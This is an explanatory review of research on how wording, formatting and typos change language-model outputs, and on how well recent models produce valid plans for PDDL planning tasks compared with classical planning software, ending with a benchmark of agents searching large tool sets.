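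Paraphrasing the instructions usually left the categories unchanged but often made the output format invalid. With Qwen2.5 7B, 98.6% of outputs contained readable JSON under the original instructions and only 31.2% under one of the paraphrases, although the chosen categories agreed 94% of the time. In one example, the model named the right category but left out the brackets around a list, making the whole output invalid. Chance was not the main cause, since 98.4% of the texts led to readable JSON in all three runs of the original instructions. Mistral 7B produced readable JSON at least 96% of the time under every wording. Olmo 3 7B was unstable in both format and category, even when the prompt stayed the same.

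The study tested only small models and no commercial systems, but it shows why a lenient judge can miss a failure that would stop an automated process.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

A February 2026 study by Kostić and colleagues seems to contradict the finding that paraphrase has little effect. They tested 23 models, from a Gemma 3 with 270 million weights to a Qwen3 with 235 billion, on questions in which another model had replaced words with synonyms or changed the grammar, for instance from active to passive. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and grammar changes by 1.6. GPT-5 mini lost 9.3 points with synonyms and 1.8 with grammar changes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 8.8 and 2.1.

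Two models appear in both this study and Brittlebench, with very different results. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU when Kostić and colleagues substituted synonyms, but only 0.8 on average over six tests when Romanou and colleagues changed the vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.1 points in the first case and gained 2.7 in the second. The choice of benchmarks explains at most part of the difference. A more likely cause is that Kostić and colleagues also replaced words in the answer options, where "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", whereas Romanou and colleagues describe paraphrasing the questions.

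Kostić and colleagues' results on SQuAD, a reading test, support this explanation. The correct answer in SQuAD is a phrase in a passage, and their instructions prohibited changing that phrase. Synonyms lowered scores by 3.4 points on a measure of word overlap, not much more than the 2.7 points for altered grammar. Because some of the MMLU questions became harder, the 7.7-point drop there is a poor estimate of how much harmless rewording affects a model.

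On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy when words were replaced with synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. The same problem affects this finding, because a model that is already guessing has little accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 1B scored only 25.7% on the original questions, about the level of chance, and lost 0.9 points. On SQuAD and on a medical test, larger models tended to lose less.

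Model rankings on MMLU barely changed, with a Kendall's τ of 0.98 after synonym edits and 0.99 after grammatical ones. Rankings were less stable on SQuAD (0.93 and 0.87) and on the medical test (0.89 and 0.87).

### Medical questions and opinions

The medical test, AMEGA, has 135 open questions across 20 cases written by physicians. A model marks the answers against clinical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the average score by 1.25 points, and changing the grammar lowered it by 0.54. Synonyms lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 2.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.1. These losses are modest, but an average over cases cannot rule out a serious error in one of them.

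*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* reaches the more alarming conclusion that even minor changes in phrasing can alter clinical advice. In one example, a patient with a long history of smoking has a chronic lung disease. A model diagnoses it correctly from the original text and from a version with synonyms, although its output for the second version uses the wrong field names. After a change in sentence structure, the model answers that the patient has fluid in the lungs.

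The evidence for the general claim is weak. The tested models include GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and BioBERT, an older type of model for analysing medical text, so the results reveal little about current chatbots. The synonyms are also questionable. For example, the study describes replacing "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. The study also reports that models perform better with synonyms than with altered structure, but Kostić and colleagues found the reverse on AMEGA.

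Questions about opinions and values have no correct answer, so researchers can only check whether a model gives the same answer each time. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each. People checked the paraphrases, and the models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". DeepSeek's reasoning model and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered consistently but disagreed with the other models more often.

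Alhetelah and Ahmad suggest that training methods and reasoning matter more for stability than size does, but five models that differ in all these respects at once are too few to separate the causes. Whatever the cause, if a model's answer to an opinion question changes with the phrasing, a survey that uses only one phrasing cannot establish what view the model generally expresses.

### Longer conversations and newer models

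Researchers also found in 2025 that models do worse when a user gives instructions over several turns of a conversation instead of all at once. By the last turn, the model has received the same information either way, but it has already replied to earlier messages without knowing the whole task, and those replies remain in its context. The loss may therefore come from the model's premature answers as much as from the user's wording. Brittlebench does not test this, and Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts may combine noise, ambiguity and earlier conversation in more complicated ways than their edits do.

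GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, are the newest large models in these experiments. There are no comparable results for the leading models of late 2026, and no Brittlebench results for GPT-5 with more than minimal reasoning. It is therefore unknown whether the best current systems still lose several points under heavy typing noise.

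## Why wording moves the output, and what reduces the effect

### Proposed causes

A language model learns to predict how texts continue, so anything in a prompt that helps with the prediction, including the prompt's style, can affect the output. A question worded like a textbook tends to precede a textbook answer, while the same question in slang tends to precede a forum reply.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that specific prompts reduce the effect of wording. The researchers used one model to rewrite each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways, a second to answer all 132,000 versions, including the originals, and a third to score the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with high and steady scores contained more technical terms, such as "algorithm", and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". A program that added both to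 prompts reduced the variance of the scores on coding tasks by 40.7%. A specific prompt may well leave fewer kinds of continuation open. But some of the rewritten prompts were deliberately vague or contained unrelated background, and a program that adds requirements changes the task as well as the style.

A model may also be biased towards certain answers before taking the question into account. The master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) lists three such biases that Zhao and colleagues tried to correct: towards the most common label among the solved examples, towards the labels of the last examples, and towards words that are common in general. In multiple-choice tests, models can also favour an option because of its letter. A change of format can strengthen or weaken these biases, and so change the answer when the options are close. The best evidence for this explanation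 is that subtracting the bias often makes results steadier, but it applies mainly to choices from a short list and does little to explain the effect of wording on essays or programs.

Typos and stray spaces change the tokens. A misspelled word may split into several fragments. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) compared typos, formatting errors and paraphrases of one to three words. In most of their tests, typos changed the models' internal activity the most and paraphrases the least. They attribute this to broken tokens but did not test that explanation separately. Broken tokens cannot explain every case, because the quotation marks that lowered Qwen3 8B's score in Brittlebench left the words between them intact.

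A model trained on a task in only a few formats may learn the format along with the task. Sadrieh tested this by training two small models on one to about six formats per dataset. Training on more formats generally raised the score under the worst format, though each added format helped less than the one before. Scores still differed widely between formats, so training on too few formats is at most part of the cause.

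### Distance between prompts inside the model

Liu and Chu give a mathematical account of how two prompts with the same meaning produce different outputs. They treat the part of the model after a given layer as a function. This function takes h, the list of numbers that the layer produces for the prompt's last token, and returns the logarithm of π(y | h), the probability of a particular next token y, such as the letter of the correct option.

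Two wordings give two lists, h_0 and h_1. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a known point by a straight line, which here gives

log π(y | h_1) − log π(y | h_0) ≈ ∇log π(y | h_0) · (h_1 − h_0)

The gradient ∇log π(y | h_0) contains, for each number in h_0, the rate at which the log probability changes when that number changes slightly. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the result cannot be larger than the product of the two lists' lengths, so that approximately

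|log π(y | h_1) − log π(y | h_0)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h_0)‖ · ‖h_1 − h_0‖

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the gradient has a length of 0.05 and the two representations are 10 apart. The log probability can then change by at most about 0.5, which is a factor of 1.65. An answer with a probability of 50% under one wording would have between 30% and 82% under the other.

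The account predicts that wording can matter more when two prompts are further apart inside the model or when the output reacts more steeply to that difference. The distance and the steepness, or gradient, together give an upper bound on how much the output can change. Liu and Chu measured both in 11 models with up to 4 billion weights, using 12 templates. In the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2, the distance grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

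They then replaced a model's representation of one wording at a chosen layer with its representation of another wording, and let the remaining layers run. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability was originally 2.49, equivalent to one probability being about twelve times the other. It fell to 1.66 when they made the replacement a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 at three quarters. This confirms that the difference in output passes through these representations, which is expected because the experiment copies part of one prompt's processing into the other's.

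An upper bound limits how far the output can move but doesn't establish that it will move. If the difference between two representations is at right angles to the gradient, even a large distance has no first-order effect. The straight-line approximation is also reliable only for small distances, and a distance of 70 may not be small. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier they trained grouped pictures of the same kind together. But they scaled the image representations to equal length before measuring distances and apparently didn't do this for the language models, so part of the growth in distance may only reflect larger numbers in later layers. They also report in the main text that moving tokens out of position has a larger effect than swapping in synonyms, but report the opposite in an appendix.

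Most importantly, the formula does not explain why training leaves two equivalent prompts far apart, or show whether bringing them together would help. Sadrieh trained two small models to represent different wordings of the same question more similarly than different questions. The training achieved this for the last token of the prompt, but neither model became steadier or more accurate, and one lost 4.4 points. This suggests that similar representations are not enough, but it doesn't directly refute Liu and Chu's formula, because the experiment measured the angle between representations and the formula uses the distance.

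### Subtracting the leaning towards a label

Calibration estimates how much a model favours each answer regardless of the question and then removes that preference. Zhao and colleagues estimated it by giving the model an input without content, such as "N/A". A later method, Batch Calibration, uses a batch of B real questions and needs no correct answers for them. For question x_i in prompt format C, it chooses the label y with the highest value of

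log p(y | x_i, C) − (1/B) Σ_j log p(y | x_j, C)

Suppose a model sorts film reviews, and its log probabilities average −0.3 for "positive" and −1.5 for "negative". For one review they are −0.6 and −0.8, so the uncorrected answer is "positive". Subtracting the averages gives −0.3 for "positive" and 0.7 for "negative", so the answer becomes "negative", because the model gave "positive" a lower score than it usually does and "negative" a higher one.

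*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion weights, using 52 tasks and ten formats. Average accuracy rose for all eight models, and the spread between the best and worst formats fell significantly for six. The method adds negligible computation but needs the probabilities of the possible answers, which commercial services do not always provide.

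Batch Calibration also assumes that the labels are about equally common. If 90% of the reviews are positive, the method subtracts some correct information. When Seleznyov and colleagues built test sets with 90% of the cases in one class, Batch Calibration's average rank among five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, the largest change for any of them.

Comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, instead of reading what the model writes, gives part of the improvement without calibration. For Gemma 2 9B, this raised accuracy from 55% to 66% and cut the standard deviation between formats from 16 points to 1.5. Hua and colleagues found the opposite, but they compared this method with a lenient judge, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues compared it with a program that accepted only exact matches.

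### Voting over several prompts

A user can also ask the same question in several ways and combine the answers. *Mind Your Format* (2024) introduced template ensembles, which average each answer's probability across formats. In Seleznyov and colleagues' tests, averaging reduced the spread significantly for four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because a single bad format could distort the average.

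A majority vote is less vulnerable to one bad format and works without access to probabilities. On ten tasks, voting reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, and left accuracy almost unchanged. Before voting, the spread on individual tasks could reach 8 to 10 points.

Voting can make answers more stable without making them more accurate. In the earlier example of four questions in five wordings, the model answered question B correctly in four wordings and question C in two. If its wrong answers agree, a vote always gets B right and C wrong. Accuracy is then 50%, slightly below the 55% average for a single wording. Voting over five prompts also takes five calls, and it's hard to apply to long outputs, which rarely match closely enough to be counted.

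### Training on varied formats

Fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model, is done once rather than at each use, but its results are uneven. Seleznyov and colleagues used LoRA, a form that needs less computation because it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training on examples in several formats raised accuracy considerably, but the spread between formats fell significantly for only one of the eight models and rose for another. *LoRA Soups* (2024) describes a variant that trains separate LoRA weights on different formats and merges them. Merging one pair gave steady results on four new formats, but merging another pair failed.

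A larger experiment gave better results with small models. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained two Llama and two Qwen models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different kinds of task. Each dataset had several prompt templates written by people. Rouge-L scores, from 0 to 1, measured how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the model's answer in the same order. Training on all the templates in turn, rather than on one per dataset, raised the score under the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3 0.6B.

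With Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, several multi-template methods significantly lowered the worst score. Across the methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance. Two methods that explicitly reward similar outputs or similar internal representations across templates mostly did no better than simply varying the templates.

Putting four solved examples in the prompt is an alternative that needs no training. With Qwen3 8B, it gave a worst-template score of 0.469, compared with 0.477 to 0.485 for the best training methods. But the model has to process those examples again on every call.

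### Training for "prompt-agnostic" models

The gains may be modest partly because different templates push the weights in different directions. For each weight, training computes a gradient that indicates whether to increase or decrease it. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that when a batch contained all the templates of the same examples, at least two templates produced gradients in opposite directions for 57% to 64% of the weights. Ordinary training averages these gradients, so opposing ones partly cancel out.

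Sadrieh's thesis proposes Prompt-TIES to resolve the conflict. It computes a separate gradient for each template and sets the smallest 20% of each gradient's entries to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining values to find the dominant sign and averages only the values with that sign. If three templates give +4, +2 and −3 for a weight, the ordinary average is 1, while Prompt-TIES discards the −3 and uses 3. A variant, Prompt-DARE, removes 20% of the entries at random and scales up the rest.

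The aim is to make answers to individual questions more consistent across wordings. In the same four-question example, the spread is 25 points in the overall score but averages 50 points on individual questions, so half of the variation doesn't show up in the overall scores. In Sadrieh's experiments, that share averaged 54%.

The table compares Prompt-TIES with ordinary training on the same templates in random order. The variance measures how much a question's score changes across templates, counting only questions the model can solve under at least one template.

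| Model | Average score, ordinary | Average score, Prompt-TIES | Variance, ordinary | Variance, Prompt-TIES | Worst template, ordinary | Worst template, Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.548 | 0.541 | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.441 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.114 | 0.067 | 0.309 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.658 | 0.643 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.523 | 0.536 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.434 | 0.367 |

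For the two small models, the variance roughly halves, but the worst template does no better. For the large models, most of the advantage disappears. Sadrieh suspects that LoRA is the cause, but only the large models used it, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of size. The result also depends on the scoring method. When the program compared the probabilities of the permitted answers instead, the variance fell only from 0.165 to 0.151 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.064 to 0.063 for Qwen3 0.6B.

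The method requires no extra computation when the model is used, but training requires storing one gradient per template, so ten templates take ten times the usual memory for gradients. No one has yet shown that it works on models as large as the ones companies deploy.

### Which changes a model should ignore

Some prompt sensitivity is necessary, because a model that gave the same reply to every prompt would be useless. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* that a prompt directs the model's attention and defines the task, so not every effect of wording should be treated as instability. In their view, researchers should ask in which direction an output moves as well as how much.

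In one experiment, Kim and colleagues give three small models pairs of sentences and ask whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Some prompts emphasise contradictions, and others emphasise missing information. The researchers count how often the answer changes and check whether prompts that emphasise contradictions help the models find more of the real ones. An instruction to look for contradictions should have that effect, whereas a trivial change such as a doubled space should not affect the answer.

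The experiment also exposes a problem with the objection. The sentences stay the same, so under the answer-key rule their relation does too, and a model that reports a contradiction only when told to look for one is wrong in one of the two cases. Following the emphasis can be reasonable for borderline pairs, but when a pair is clear, the model should reach the same answer even after looking harder.

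Developers therefore have to choose which changes a model should ignore, and the training methods already involve this choice. Sadrieh removed templates that turned a dataset's task into a different one, and trained most of the models only on templates that called for the same answer. CoIN, one of the more elaborate methods in the comparison, pulls together the representations of one question in two templates. It also pushes apart those of two questions that share a template but have different answers, so that the model does not ignore the difference. A robustness test can also include pairs such as "Australia" and "Austria", and count the same answer to both as a failure.

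## Producing a plan: from failure to parity with planning software

Critics also say that language models plan badly. Planning means deciding which steps to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. It is separate from execution, which means carrying out the steps, and a model can fail at execution even when given a perfect plan.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, illustrate planning with a truck that must take a package from Paris to London. A planning task of this kind has four parts. The objects are the truck, the package and the two cities. In the initial state, the truck and the package are in Paris, and a route connects the cities. The goal is for the package to be in London. The actions are what the truck can do, each with preconditions, which must hold before the action, and effects, which hold after it.

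| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load the package in city X | The truck and the package are in X | The package is in the truck and no longer in X |
| Drive from X to Y | The truck is in X, and a route connects X and Y | The truck is in Y and no longer in X |
| Unload the package in city X | The truck is in X, and the package is in the truck | The package is in X and no longer in the truck |

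The plan "load in Paris, drive to London, unload in London" works. If the truck drives to London first, it can't load the package there, because the package is still in Paris.

Researchers usually write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A domain file defines the types of object, the possible relations between them and the actions. A task file adds the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. In PDDL, the driving action looks like this:

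```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))
```

Because everything is explicit, a program can check a plan. Let s_0 be the initial state and s_t the state after action a_t. A plan of T actions is valid if the preconditions of every a_t hold in s_{t−1} and the goal holds in s_T. The checker goes through the plan once, updates the list of facts after each action, and stops if a precondition fails. It needs no reference solution and accepts any plan that works. The usual checker is VAL.

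Finding a plan can be much harder than checking one. Suppose one truck has to deliver ten packages among ten cities. Each package can be in any city or in the truck, and the truck can be in any city, so there are 11¹⁰ × 10, or about 259 billion, possible states. If direct routes connect all the cities, the truck can deliver the packages one at a time in at most 40 actions (drive, load, drive and unload for each package). The checker only has to go through those actions.

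That plan is valid but probably longer than necessary, since the truck could carry several packages at once. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires one that is as short as possible. Going through a plan once cannot show that it is as short as possible, because that requires ruling out every shorter plan.

### The sceptical case, 2022 to 2024

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues developed PlanBench, a set of planning tasks for language models, from 2022 onwards. Its tasks came from established planning domains, which are families of tasks that share the same actions. In Blocksworld, for example, a hand moves blocks one at a time to build a given arrangement of towers. The tasks were small, and according to Corrêa and colleagues, those in Blocksworld had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps.

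The models still did badly. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, summarise the early finding that the models' plans often looked plausible but failed the check. This was especially common with obfuscated tasks, which replace names with meaningless strings. In the delivery task, for example, "drive" might become "xk3" and "Paris" "p07". Planning software performs the same on both versions because it uses only the task's structure.

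Attempts to help the models had mixed results. Written reasoning improved Blocksworld plans only when the prompt explained a narrow, problem-specific procedure. Asking a model to criticise its own plans made them worse, while feedback from a reliable external checker made them better. The first reasoning models did much better than their predecessors but remained unreliable on larger and obfuscated tasks. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) cites results for OpenAI's o1-preview on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them. The model solved about 10% to 12% of the puzzles on its own and about 43% when combined with external planning software.

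In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models cannot plan but can help with planning. They proposed a design called LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests a plan and an external verifier checks it. If the plan fails, the model receives the errors and tries again. The argument for this design has four main premises:

1. Models retrieve plans. They recall and adapt similar text from training instead of working out which actions lead to the goal.
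2. Models cannot simulate how actions change a situation, because they have no internal model of the world.
3. Models cannot reliably find the mistakes in their own plans.
4. Nothing in the way a model generates text guarantees that a plan is valid.

The main evidence that the models were retrieving plans was that their performance collapsed when actions and objects were renamed. Renaming leaves the task the same, so a system that reasons about its structure should still be able to solve it. The collapse shows that the models depended on familiar names, but not that they only retrieved, because familiar names can also help a system that reasons. A person who had never seen a delivery plan would probably still take longer and make more mistakes with "xk3" and "p07" than with "drive" and "Paris".

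### The comparison with planning software

Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on much larger tasks. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software, and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. VAL checked each plan, and any valid plan counted.

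The competing programs were LAMA, a common baseline in such studies, and two winners of the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The table compares Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of the three overall, with two language models from the 2026 version of the study. Obfuscation does not affect the planner's results.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
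|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange towers of blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile: robots paint a pattern on a floor | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: a lift takes passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: planetary vehicles collect samples and send data | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
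| Sokoban: push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport: vehicles deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total (360 tasks) | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-5 was level with LAMA, which solved 204 tasks, while DecStar solved 227. Among earlier OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 standard tasks and no obfuscated ones. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains the improvement.

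Gemini's lead of 11 tasks, with one attempt at each, is closer to parity than to a clear victory. The lead also depends on the choice of domains. In Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions, Gemini solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu. In the other six domains combined, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 and Gemini 156.

The largest gap was in Rovers, where tasks involve coordinating up to 29 vehicles. Gemini solved 16 of them, Scorpion Maidu 31 and LAMA 34. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner cannot come out, so one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Miconic, by contrast, a lift can simply fetch and deliver its passengers one at a time. All three planners solved every Miconic task, but Gemini failed on nine. Some of these plans have more than 1,400 steps, so Gemini may have found a correct method but made a mistake while writing out the plan. Length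 alone doesn't explain the failures, though, because GPT-5 produced one valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps.

### What changed on obfuscated tasks

The newest model depended least on names. Obfuscating them reduced the number of solved tasks by 41% for DeepSeek-R1, 26% for GPT-5, 13% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro could still solve most of the obfuscated tasks, but it used many more reasoning tokens on them, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

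A model may also recognise a familiar domain from its structure. Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for obfuscated tasks and found that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, so it could draw on what it had learned about them in training. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Recognition was probably not the main reason for its success, because obfuscation cost it no more tasks in the domains it never identified, where the number solved fell from 141 to 134, than in those it recognised, where the number fell from 104 to 97.

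This is good evidence against simple recall, with one reservation. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Google's public interface provides only a summary of a Gemini model's reasoning. The model could therefore have recognised a domain without this appearing in the summary.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) found a much larger effect of renaming, but in an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B. The experiment used the same 40 small Blocksworld tasks throughout, with more and more of the action and relation names replaced. The model solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40% with all replaced. It always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible as more names were replaced. With only 40 tasks,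 the size of the drop is uncertain, and the result does not apply to the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested.

### The difference in computing cost

Scorpion Maidu and the other planners run on one processor core and typically solve a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners, even when they solve as many tasks.

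So language models match planning software in the number of tasks solved, but not in efficiency. Anyone who already has a task in PDDL has little reason to pay for a language model, except in domains such as Childsnack where the planners do poorly. The models are more useful when a task is described only in ordinary language, which planning software cannot read.

### Which sceptical premises survive

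The best models now do more than retrieve plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 new tasks in which the names had no meaning, nearly as many as the strongest planning software. Models still do better with familiar names and domains, so training matters, but it matters for human planners too.

The claim that models cannot simulate the effects of actions has also become hard to defend, at least when a model can write out its reasoning. A valid plan of several hundred steps requires some way of tracking what has changed. Bohnet and colleagues found that when Gemini 3 Pro solved Blocksworld problems, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest possible plan, whether that plan was long or short. One would expect this steady rate if the model works through the changes one at a time, but it does not establish how the model represents them internally or whether it could plan without writing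 anything down.

Whether self-criticism helps is less settled. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested agents based on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 2.0 models, in which a second call to the same model reviewed every proposed action. The review never improved the success rate. GPT-4o solved 40% of the solvable tasks without it and 35% with it. But the researchers deliberately chose models without special training for reasoning. Newer models often check their work within the chain of thought. In the summaries that Bohnet and colleagues print, for example, Gemini 3 Pro checks block names and the order of moves. The total number of solved tasks does not show how many errors these checks catch.

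The same four older models rarely identified tasks that had no solution. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made some tasks impossible, for instance by removing the only truck in the destination city, and the models identified them as impossible in 32 of 360 attempts (9%). The models wrongly labelled a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their results do not show whether newer models are better at identifying impossible tasks.

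Language models still cannot guarantee that their plans are valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 standard tasks, and a user without a checker could mistake an invalid plan for a valid one. Planning software usually fails more safely, by running out of time or memory without returning a plan. An external verifier is therefore still worth having, but the reason is now the same as for testing any unreliable component, and the need for one doesn't imply that the model cannot plan.

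A verifier's check is only as good as the PDDL description of the task, which someone has to write. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, let language models write the description from ordinary text, pass it to a planner and correct it over several rounds. On four sets of PlanBench tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 7% to 49% alone and 90% to 100% with the planner. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% to 99% alone, so the planner could add little. On long Sokoban corridors, the planner reduced Gemini's success rate from 76% to 68%.

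GPT-5.4's low score without the planner is surprising, given that the older GPT-5 solved much larger tasks in tests by Corrêa and colleagues. GPT-5-mini marked the answers, and repeated marking of the same GPT-5.4 answers gave success rates that differed by 6 to 10 points, which is too little to explain the low score. The settings or the form of the prompts may have contributed, so the size of the improvement is a poor guide to how much planners help in general.

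### Shortest plans

Finding an optimal plan is harder than finding a valid one, and Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning. When Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a Blocksworld task, it often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the towers, which always works but can waste many moves.

Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld tasks for which a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. In the basic version, the blocks needed for the new tower are all in different towers, and the bottom one is already on the table. Every block lying on top of a needed block takes two actions to remove, one to lift it and one to put it down. Each needed block except the bottom one then takes two more actions to put in place. If T is the set of needed blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks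 on top of b, the shortest plan has the length

C = Σ_{b∈T} 2 · depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

In one example, block b3 must end up on block b16. Seven blocks lie on top of b3 and three on top of b16, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

The counts are less impressive than the abstract's description of the model as following the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision". In the tests that increased the number of needed blocks from 4 to 220, Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58% of the tasks but found a shortest plan for only 21%. When two needed blocks were in the same tower, it again solved about 58% but found a shortest plan for only 10%. Its valid plans for these tasks were typically 25% to 35% too long.

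The planners did worse in these tests, but under unfavorable conditions. A program that guarantees shortest plans failed on every task within its 60-second limit, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. LAMA had difficulty at about 25 needed blocks. The basic tasks also have a simple solution, clearing each needed block and then stacking them, so a short program written for this puzzle would find a shortest plan every time. Gemini 3 Pro found this method without being told, which is an achievement, but the result is weak evidence that it can find shortest plans where no such method exists.

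A model can also help a planner find shortest plans without writing the plan itself. *LeanPlan* (2026) uses a language model to write heuristics, which are rules for estimating how many steps remain. Search methods such as A* can guarantee a shortest plan if the heuristic never overestimates that number, and the system supplies proofs that its heuristics meet this condition.

### When the actions are not given in advance

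In a PDDL task, the prompt lists every possible action. An agent in a large company may have thousands of tools, too many to list, and has to search for the ones it needs. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) tests this situation. Despite its name, it is quite different from PlanBench. It has 327 online retail tasks and 1,665 tools, and the agent can see only the tools its searches return, at most 30 at a time.

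Suppose the agent must find out whether a customer has received a refund. A tool can look up the refund, but it requires an order number, and the agent has only the customer's name, so it must find another tool to get the order number from the name. The actual tasks need at least five to nine tool calls, and the agent has up to 100 turns. Some tools are marked as unreliable, and a careful agent should avoid them.

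Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most tasks, at 77.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 63.1%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 52.2% and GPT-5.4 51.9%, while the two smallest models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, solved none. More successful models tended to search backwards from the goal as well as forwards from the information they had. With only ten models in the comparison, searching in both directions may be something that stronger models do rather than the reason they succeed.

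When an agent in a failed run made a call that brought it no closer to the answer, 78% of the time it had already found a tool that would have helped. Agents tended to choose from their most recent search results, even when an earlier search had returned something better. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, took a wrong turn and never made progress again.

Liu and colleagues also replaced some useful tools with faulty or misleading ones, always leaving at least one way to solve the task. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest. The most harmful tools failed silently, for instance by returning "tuna" as the status of a refund. Telling the agents to keep exploring after a wrong answer raised most models' accuracy by less than five points.

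These scores measure more than planning. An agent can plan correctly and still fail because it searches badly, enters an invalid argument or trusts a faulty result. But the agent may also have to change its plan when an action does not have its expected effect, a difficulty that PDDL tasks leave out.

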